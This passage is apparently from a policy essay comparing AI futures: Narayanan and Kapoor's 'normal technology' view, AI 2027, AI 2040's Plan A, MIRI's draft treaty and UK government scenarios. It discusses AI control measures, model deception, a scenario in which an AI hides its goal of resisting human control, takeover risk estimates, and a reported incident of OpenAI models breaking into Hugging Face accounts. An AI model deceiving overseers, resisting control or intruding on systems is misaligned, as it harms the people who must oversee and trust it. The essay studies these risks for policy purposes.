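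Many people fear that AI will become more capable, gain power as a result, and then escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on keeping AI from gaining that power. Forecasters who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can do this with a vastly capable system, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals.

Engineers already have ways to do this with ordinary software. They can give a program only the permissions its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it for odd behaviour, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. They do not want a human to approve every action, because they think the approver would start approving actions without checking them, or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival.

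Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the market to reward companies that keep their AI systems under control, because a system that took its orders too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they admit that social media turned out differently. Researchers still dispute how much harm its algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Markets seem to reward safety mainly when customers can tell which product harmed them.

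A system that behaved well to win trust, and misbehaved later, would be a harder problem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. Their confidence depends on the claim that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. To make this claim testable, they predict that AI will not clearly outperform trained teams of humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI did become that persuasive, it might be able to mislead the people who decide what access to give it.

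### Why they prefer resilience to restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend strengthening society's resilience now through measures such as research on AI risks, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and support for people who defend computer systems. They expect these measures to help whatever AI turns out to be.

They list other measures separately, including increasing competition, releasing open-weight models and having several regulators instead of one. They concede that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

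Kapoor and Narayanan reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. Their practical objection is that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so a government would need ever harsher measures to keep control. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they add that AI has no physical bottleneck as hard to obtain as the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. Advanced chips come closest. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure, but a weak way to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

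Another objection to restriction is that it makes society fragile. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread widely in the 2000s. A country that counts on keeping a model secret is also poorly prepared if someone leaks it. And restrictions can keep defenders from using AI to find holes in their own systems before attackers do.

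Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences close to where the harm occurs. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can detect a suspicious pattern. Against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic biology products and track access to dangerous materials.

They doubt that governments can find a compromise, because concentrating AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence but would worsen the dangers they consider more likely, such as abuse of power and inequality. They also don't want officials to decide by weighing probabilities, because there are no similar past events from which to estimate them.

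By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that some restriction could be useful for a while. They wrote that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. But they argued that if restriction provides only a few months, the urgent task is to use that time to build resilience.

Building resilience requires a competent state. A president can restrict a handful of companies by decree, but resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies to improve their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at this kind of work, after decades of accumulating procedures and ways to block decisions. They want to fix ordinary policymaking rather than bypass it. If that doesn't work, their preferred policy could fail too, even if they are right about how slowly AI spreads.

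### What the view holds fixed

Narayanan and Kapoor think economic change would be gradual even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, so growth in compute matters little to this argument. The number of leading developers matters more, because if two or three companies got years ahead of everyone else, restrictions on them would be easier to enforce and would provide more time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's broadest assumption, which appears near the end of the essay, is that AI resembles past technologies closely enough for established patterns of diffusion to apply, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Three narrower assumptions follow from it or support it.

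The first is that institutions keep working and have time to adapt. They support the claim about time by noting in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in highly consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. They also acknowledge that regulators could act too late if this changed. They are less firm in defending the claim that institutions will keep working, which by 2026 was closer to a hope about what governments might do.

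The second is that people continue to decide where AI is used and how much authority it has. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this at length with arguments about markets, regulation and engineering, but they leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. This is a large omission, because an army that fears defeat may have a stronger reason than a hospital to hand decisions to a machine before it is reliable.

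The third is that no feedback loop inside the developers makes their progress outpace everything else. The essay rejects a fast takeoff and predicts that AI's role in AI research will grow gradually. In their guide, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they had said so little about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They thought the field was nowhere near achieving it. They also thought it would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie in the outside world, where a better technical design cannot remove them. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement was achieved.

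By July 2026 that concession had become part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He acknowledged that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, and that his own field had to adapt before others. But he was not very worried about self-improvement, and argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October he was still arguing that AI is a normal technology, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

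All three assumptions are explicit, and events have challenged the third most. METR's November estimate of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's work suggests that part of the loop is already running. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic had reported in May that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's products and systems. He adds that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. A faster loop would not by itself disprove what Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and factories, but it would make it riskier to rely on the slowness of those institutions for safety.

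### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, researchers from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for predictions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted an article that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of AI 2027 revised with Narayanan and Kapoor. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points of agreement.

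Both sides agree that AI is broadly a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, including learning and adapting to new situations, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if somebody developed and deployed it within the next decade, but they disagree about whether that will happen. AI 2027 predicts that it will happen as a result of automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers could not build strong AGI in a laboratory, because the system would have to learn through slow contact with the real world.

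Both camps expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029. They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 camp agreed only narrowly. Its members' median forecasts for its arrival were 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland).

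The agreement on timing lasted about a year. In November 2026 Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, the researcher he was debating, put that chance at about 20 per cent. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

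The joint article does not list the evidence that would change either side's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest, accepting that their view will have failed, or will no longer be useful, if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the decade. The article also repeats their footnote about self-improvement. The AI 2027 side names no equivalent result, but its argument suggests that its central prediction would have failed if companies fully automated AI research and progress did not speed up dramatically. The two groups were working together on measures that could distinguish the two futures before either arrived.

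The recommendations they share mostly concern information and caution:

- Developers should publish their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should examine models regularly during training, as well as at the end.
- Governments should hire people who can track the technology, and should strengthen protection for whistleblowers.
- Nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
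- Researchers should keep working on alignment, and everyone should treat each AI system as possibly misaligned.

They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. The list does not include export controls, approval before release or a treaty. Auditing during training would still go further than many product rules, because it would cover unreleased models. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete action from the US federal government on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, although both camps supported all three.

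### Does slow adoption mean slow danger?

Slow adoption might suggest that AI is not urgent. If AI causes harm only when people use it, and people adopt it slowly, the harm should also arrive slowly. A faulty medical system would fail in a few hospitals before it reached thousands. Officials could watch the early failures, write rules and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this reasoning. They say that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, so there is less need to worry about the speed of development.

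The reasoning works for harms that depend on wide use, such as mass unemployment, biased hiring or accidents in medicine, but not for misuse. A criminal who wants to break into a bank with AI does not need a procurement process, a training programme or a regulator's approval. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point themselves, and their argument about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The pace of adoption in the economy does not determine that.

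Slow adoption can even increase this kind of danger, because attackers can use a new model within days, while a school or hospital may take years to adopt the tools that would protect it. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Defenders recovered through better software and faster repairs, but only after considerable damage. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted their reply, accepts their account of the labour market but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

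Internal deployment is another exception, because the feedback loop in AI 2027 runs inside one company and does not depend on anyone else adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the outside world would still limit what the resulting AI could do. They may be right, but figures on how many firms use AI cannot establish this, because they do not measure how much power a company's AI could gain.

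An attack in July 2026 gave both sides some support. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached four accounts, but that researchers called the attack noisy and stoppable.

Slow adoption therefore justifies patience about some policies but not others. Sarma and colleagues recommend timing each policy by the relevant evidence. Workforce policy can respond to observed changes in the labour market, whereas safety and security measures should respond to what AI systems can do. They also recommend that planners revise any assumption of a long timeline once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Under this approach, a government could reasonably wait for employment data before redesigning income support, but it should not wait for that data before securing hospital software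 or asking developers what their unreleased models can do.

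## Scenarios that assume governments act

AI 2027 depicts governments that react too late to restrain AI companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely on ordinary policymaking. Other writers assume that the United States and China agree to control how fast AI develops, then work out what the two governments should do and what would happen next. These writers assume state capacity from the start, so anyone who doubts it needs to know which parts of their advice would still apply without it.

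AI 2040 is a plan to slow AI development for about a decade. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, would stop development for as long as necessary, possibly decades. The two proposals largely agree about the danger but differ on how long a treaty can last and what people should do with the time.

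### The story of Plan A

AI 2040 recommends a course it calls Plan A. The AI Futures Project writes that superintelligence would have arrived in the story in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, goes through the scenario and its supplements year by year. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI becomes the biggest issue of the 2028 election. In 2029 the President proposes international cooperation and China accepts. Beijing already fears job losses, unrest, rogue AI and what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first. The two countries pause all new training, and by the end of the year most of the world has joined them in a body called the Consortium.

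Research restarts in 2030 under four principles:

- Buy time: developers slow down whenever they need to in order to be highly confident of safety.
- Total research transparency: companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, while customers' use of the models stays private.
- Diffuse AI broadly: dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the frontier, which they can do because the leaders have slowed down and published their methods.
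- Reversibility: progress comes mainly from larger amounts of compute. Nobody can recall an algorithm once it has leaked, but a government can switch off a data centre.

By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium pauses again. For five years, huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment. In 2040 regulators begin to loosen the limits, and companies move carefully towards superintelligence.

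Change would still feel fast during the slowdown. In the story, the economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032. AIs and robots do 20 per cent of labour that year, measured by economic value, and 85 per cent in 2035.

### How each side would check the other

The two governments do not trust each other, so the plan has to work even if both want to cheat. Scott Alexander, who contributed to AI 2040 but is not a listed author, describes the method in three steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

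The countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. They then find existing chips using sales records and the high power consumption of large data centres. Finally, they move almost all of these chips into licensed data centres, where auditors from the other side install monitoring equipment. Alexander thinks this equipment would take one to two years to get ready.

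According to Hamamoto, the scenario's search begins when companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $100 million, declare their purchases. Within a year, the Consortium has accounted for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100s. Investigators fail to trace about 1 per cent of sales, mainly because smugglers kept no records and some chips are no longer in use. Using satellite images, they find half of the missing chips, and both governments offer money and legal amnesty to people who hand over the rest.

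Alexander puts the share of existing chips that the two countries could find slightly lower, at 98.5 per cent. He reports the team's estimate that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan has a deadline.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and said later monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. Time is a bigger problem. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that the project's own assessment lists many essential systems that do not yet exist. Core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule, yet in the scenario the two countries go from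 prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

### Data centres as hostages

Compute keeps growing during the slowdown, which makes a later collapse of the deal dangerous. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal collapsed after several years, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before, so it would go faster than the race the deal had prevented.

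AI 2040's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", a variation on the nuclear threat that deterred both sides in the Cold War. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its new ones in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy the centres to stop them. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Both sides would be left with roughly the compute they had before the deal, and the attacks would target data centres instead of cities.

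Friedman thinks this arrangement could make a crisis worse. Some nuclear weapons can survive a surprise attack, so a government that receives a warning has time to check it. A data centre within a neighbour's reach would be destroyed, which gives its owner a reason to act first, perhaps on a false alarm. He adds that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own. Much of the problem arises because the plan lets compute grow. A treaty that also capped chip production would leave less compute to fight over, but it would give up much of the economic growth meant to make the deal attractive.

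### Plans B, C, D and S

The table gives Hamamoto's summary of how the authors compare Plan A with the other main courses the United States could take in 2029. The takeoff lengths and the chances of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI are Lifland's median estimates, and the last column shows the range across five authors.

| Plan | American policy | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
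|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotage China's AI programme and spend the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Let the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Race at almost full speed | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
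| S | Halt frontier development for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The estimates have changed a good deal. In an earlier set of lettered plans, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), one of AI 2040's authors, put the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under a ten-year slowdown with strong international cooperation. AI 2040's individual authors now put it at 19 to 30 per cent under Plan A.

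In Plan B, the President merges the leading American companies' staff, chips and algorithms into one project under presidential control. Cyberattacks between the two countries turn into physical sabotage, and by 2031 the President has to choose between handing power to the AIs and moving closer to war. Plan D is much like the race in AI 2027, and all five authors who gave estimates consider it the most likely course. Plan D leaves time for only about 200 researcher-years of safety work, compared with a million in Plan A.

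Plan C is the most useful comparison, because its President also tries to reach a deal with China. The talks fail because the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading company pauses on its own for a while, but resumes when its rivals catch up. AI 2040 therefore tests its own important assumption that Washington will accept inspection. When Washington refuses, there is no verified slowdown, and the best remaining options are much shorter slowdowns.

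Under Plan S, the world bans large training runs and research into better algorithms, but people can keep using existing models. The authors are sympathetic to this plan and think it might be better than their own. They also concede that it would be harder for well-meaning but inexpert regulators to get wrong. MIRI's treaty is a detailed proposal for a halt of this kind.

### What the authors state openly

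AI 2040 comes with supplements from the AI Futures Project on the plan's assumptions, how the deal might decline, and how the possible plans compare, so it is unusually easy to see how it treats the four recurring assumptions.

Compute keeps growing even during the slowdown, reaching the equivalent of 60 billion H100s in 2034, about 200 times the world total that the declaration threshold implies for 2029. The scenario ends the dominance of a few developers by design, but its verification depends on chip manufacturing being concentrated. AI spreads through the economy extremely fast, according to an economic model whose exact results the authors say they are unsure of. The plan requires capable governments, so the scenario assumes them. Alexander explains that the team made the United States wise and far-sighted "by narrative fiat", while requiring its rivals to behave believably.

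The authors think Plan A is unlikely to happen, with estimates ranging from 3 to 15 per cent. Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 per cent, but for Plan A "or something like it", which is a looser condition. Kokotajlo also told them that there was roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted the plan.

A signed deal might not last either. According to Friedman, the authors themselves estimate a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk, r, were constant, the chance of avoiding both for ten years would be (1 − r)<sup>10</sup> = 0.52, so r = 1 − 0.52<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 6.3 per cent a year.

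At that rate, the chance that the deal had failed or become badly impaired would be 28 per cent after five years, 73 per cent after 20 and 86 per cent after 30. The risk to a real deal would vary from year to year. It might be highest at the start, before the monitoring worked, or after an election that brought the deal's opponents to power. The calculation still helps in comparing plans, because a yearly risk that looks tolerable for a decade makes a halt of several decades very unlikely to last.

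A deal can also be impaired without failing. If both sides stopped sharing research, the deal might still slow them down, whereas an open return to racing would not. Even a deal that lasted only five years would have slowed both sides for that long.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) appeared in November 2025, eight months before AI 2040. It provides a full treaty text with commentary and a series of stages for reaching the agreement, rather than a story.

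The treaty regulates training runs by the number of operations they use. It bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so nobody could legally train its equal in the same way. Scher and colleagues chose such strict limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

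A limit on compute alone would not be enough, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. The treaty therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the rules harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, as well as chip monitoring, to find such research. In Plan A, by contrast, companies publish their research for everyone to use.

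The United States and China would lead an executive council and bring in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up. They expect nearly all other countries to join once they understand the risks, with sanctions for those that need more persuasion. As a last resort, members would disrupt attempts to build superintelligence.

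Scher and colleagues state several of their plan's assumptions in the main text. They believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that new ways of developing AI could weaken it. They also say that the necessary political will does not yet exist.

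They also acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and the new powers could help authoritarian governments. They still consider racing worse.

Like AI 2040, the treaty is a conditional recommendation, because its central rules need both Washington and Beijing to take part. Its technical case for acting early depends less on exactly when superintelligence arrives. Monitoring becomes harder if chips spread more widely or AI starts to speed up its own development, so a delay could make the whole approach infeasible.

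### How long a treaty lasts, and what the time is for

Alexander thinks the greatest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement falls apart before it has achieved anything. START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, and New START expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. These cases support his claim that agreements are fragile, but they lasted for such different lengths of time that they are little help in predicting how long an AI treaty would last.

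MIRI's approach depends heavily on how long a treaty would last. For a treaty to have at least an even chance of lasting 30 years, its yearly risk of failure could be no more than about 2.3 per cent, a little over a third of the constant rate implied by AI 2040's figure. A halt might achieve this if its simple rules made cheating easier to spot, or it might do worse if countries became impatient for the benefits they had given up. The estimate for Plan A is not enough to tell which is more likely, because the two treaties make different demands.

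Technical progress could also undermine a treaty that no government wants to leave. As chips and algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model on fewer machines. Alexander warns that once dangerous AI can be trained on an ordinary university's computers, neither side can be sure that the other isn't training it in secret. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to delay that point. AI 2040 instead aims to finish the most important work before then.

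Most of that work is alignment research, which AI would do. Kokotajlo thinks that humans alone would probably not solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion trustworthy AIs working at a hundred times human speed might solve it in a few years. This is the main reason for letting AI reach the level of top human experts before the long pause. If a treaty froze AI at today's level and then collapsed, the race would resume with less safety research completed.

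MIRI's proposed treaty would stop development before anyone built AI that could automate AI research, which would rule out the automated researchers that Plan A depends on. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. An AI that appeared to help with alignment might be giving its makers bad advice, and a more capable AI would be better at hiding this.

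Plan A would control the AIs until people have good reason to trust them. As Alexander describes it, they would work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from rival companies and countries would watch their work, and people would keep testing the security by trying to break it. He admits that none of this would hold a superintelligence, which is why the plan calls for a pause before one is built. Even in AI 2040's story, the case for safety through control begins to reach its limits during the pause.

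Plan A therefore looks better if treaties rarely last and expert-level AI can safely do most of the research, while a halt looks better if a treaty can last for decades or if AIs capable enough to help would already be too dangerous. It is uncertain how long a treaty would last or how safe such AIs would be, and someone pessimistic about both has little reason to be confident in either plan. Plan A can also become more like a halt, since its pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but by then the world would already have the expert-level AIs that MIRI wants to prevent.

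### Can a stress test assume its own politics?

Friedman's main objection is that AI 2040 assumes the political change its policy depends on. AI 2040 describes itself as a stress test of its policy advice, but it begins with the two governments willing to cooperate and so doesn't test the part most likely to fail.

He argues that a shared fear of AI does not produce a deal both countries would accept. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept the American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Verification can detect violations, but it does not give a country a reason to keep accepting the rules as the balance of power changes.

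Friedman also thinks the plan assumes that each country would gain the other's strengths. The United States could direct industry as China does, even though companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money and the Senate has to consent to formal treaties. China would be as open to outside auditors as the United States, even though its ruling party values secrecy and technological independence.

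The AI Futures Project replies that it is recommending Plan A's adoption and predicting only the effects that would follow. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi says that critics who object that the plan will never happen should get to work on an alternative.

This reply works for the American decision to adopt the plan. Advice can be good even if politicians are unlikely to take it, and a scenario that starts after they have taken it can still reveal problems, as this one did by showing the need for better verification technology. The reply works less well for what happens after adoption. A deal that lasts from 2029 to 2040 has to survive at least two American presidential elections, and its survival is one of the effects the authors are predicting. They also mean China's acceptance to be believable, not just assumed. Friedman's arguments about bargaining and about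 staying in the deal therefore apply even on the authors' own terms, and their 48 per cent estimate suggests they accept part of his case.

A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post says that AI 2040 takes for granted that American leaders will have come to see AI as a race to superintelligence by 2028. The reader also finds it strange that the government never takes over the AI companies. Plan B does put the leading companies under the President's control, but Plan A leaves them in private hands at a time when voters are angry about AI and politicians are looking for dramatic answers.

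Since publishing the scenario, its authors have become less convinced that a treaty has to come first. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that it may be good to start with American regulation and then extend it to other countries. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal.

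The proposals begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. After the pause, the government could require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. It could instead forbid them to use any model for AI research until nine months after its training ends. Under the most ambitious proposal, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the law would cap that risk at perhaps 1 per cent a month.

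For illustration, the authors suppose that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 per cent risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that American regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Lifland expects a better outcome from Plan A, but the United States could begin regulating without waiting for China to agree.

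## Sets of several scenarios, and what each holds fixed

AI 2027, AI as Normal Technology and AI 2040 each concentrate on one main course of events. Some organisations think nobody knows enough about AI to pick one future, so they write several scenarios and ask which policies would work in most of them. These sets vary more than a single story can, but each still holds some things fixed, as Shell's four scenarios did.

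Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. It is enough that the crisis is plausible, would matter a great deal and would require preparation. Governments taking the same approach to AI would ask how to prepare for a range of dates and outcomes, rather than when human-level systems will arrive.

GO-Science argues that more data and better calculations cannot resolve uncertainty this deep, and it does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it.

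This refusal leaves officials to estimate the probabilities themselves. If an expensive policy helps in only one of five futures, whether to pay for it depends on how likely that future is. Officials who get no estimate may treat all five as equally likely without noticing. Sarma and colleagues take a middle position: they would use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, but they also think some of the inputs, such as trends in compute, have predictive value.

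### The UK government's five futures

GO-Science wrote its first set of scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts, and published it in April 2025. It chose five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, so a scenario's inclusion in the set is little indication of how probable it is.

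For the June 2026 edition, GO-Science treated job losses and adoption as separate uncertainties, bringing the total to six, and scored each from 1 to 5. Those scores allow 15,625 combinations. GO-Science kept to five scenarios, rewriting four of its earlier ones and replacing the fifth.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
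|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high distribution score means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and almost anyone can afford the best models. The scores above come from the headings of the five narratives. The scores in GO-Science's charts and annexes sometimes differ from these by about a point.

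In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, the AI market suffers a correction, and organisations give AI little freedom to act alone. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of chips, open-weight models nearly catch up with the best closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most remote work by 2030. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise most tasks and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, unemployment reaches recession levels and much of the profit leaves Britain. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading system hides its goal of resisting human control.

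### Combinations the UK set leaves out

Adoption is slow only where capability is also low, since every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. GO-Science compares the pace of adoption to electrification in Slow Burn, the internet in Open Frontier and smartphones in Augmented Growth. In the other two scenarios, adoption is faster than for any earlier technology. None of the five has very capable AI spreading slowly, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

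GO-Science says in its list of limitations that it generally assumes more capable AI is more reliable, so people trust it and find more uses for it. It adds that capability could be high and adoption low if access were restricted, or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persisted.

Many AI researchers also separate machines outperforming humans at every task from the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey whose median date was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. The dates are a weak guide because the survey predates much recent progress and the wording of the question can move the answers by ten to 15 years, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years.

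An official who tests income support against this set will therefore see very capable AI only in economies that adopt it quickly. An official who tests cybersecurity policy won't see highly capable attackers facing hospitals that are slow to adapt.

The 2026 edition also ties competition to slow progress. GO-Science gave "AI Wild West" a capability score of 3 but gives its successor, Open Frontier, a 1, reasoning that followers can catch up more easily when the leaders slow down. Yet it also observes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed during rapid progress. The edition therefore has no scenario with fast progress and many frontier developers, although GO-Science's own evidence makes one plausible. Such a scenario would be a hard test for any policy that relies on controlling a few companies.

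Even the lowest capability score means large gains. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, and handles well-defined tasks as well as a competent assistant. GO-Science explains that the scores compare plausible outcomes for 2030, and that AI is unlikely to disappoint completely. This seems reasonable, given how much of Anthropic's code Claude was already writing in May 2026. For software at least, the lowest score may be too cautious.

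### A Britain that does not intervene

None of the scenarios includes policy intervention by the UK government. GO-Science explains that this lets officials use them to test a range of policies. If a scenario already included a British licensing law, officials would struggle to tell what a new proposal added.

Other governments do act. In Take-Off, the US government brings the leading American companies into a public-private partnership, while China nationalises its AI sector. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance agree on safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain belongs to Five Eyes, so even this set seems to include some British action.

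An annex adds three conditions for the high-adoption scenarios: investment in computing infrastructure accelerates, AI becomes much cheaper than human workers, and Britain keeps its access to foreign models. In all five scenarios, no regulation, public backlash or major redistribution of income prevents the events described.

Leaving British policy out makes the set easier to use, but officials then can't use the scenarios to test whether the government could carry out the policy under examination. They have to make their own assumption about state capacity, and they may assume success. GO-Science partly addresses this in a separate exercise on shocks, where it asks what would happen if a policy failed. In its example, government and the leading developers agree on a system of checks, which fails because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose AI across all its uses.

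### What GO-Science expects

GO-Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, but one of the expectations in its key findings is that the frontier market will remain highly concentrated towards 2030, with a few large companies keeping or increasing their dominance. Yet in its Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the frontier.

The two are compatible, because a stress test should include futures that its authors do not expect. But they serve different purposes, and a minister who reads only the findings could easily treat concentration as settled, when the finding is a judgement of probability without a number.

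People who use a set of scenarios can also fix something the set varies. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed high AI capability, reasoning that the important question was how the health system would use advanced AI. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped the other two.

That choice excluded slow technical progress. It also excluded low adoption and the only future with open competition at the frontier, since none of the remaining scenarios has an adoption score below 4 or a distribution score above 3. The department did examine how deeply the health system might adopt AI, and it consulted clinicians and regulators. Still, hospitals' experience with Epic's sepsis tool gives them good reason to study a future in which AI performs well in tests but staff rarely rely on it.

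### Five stories with ten endings

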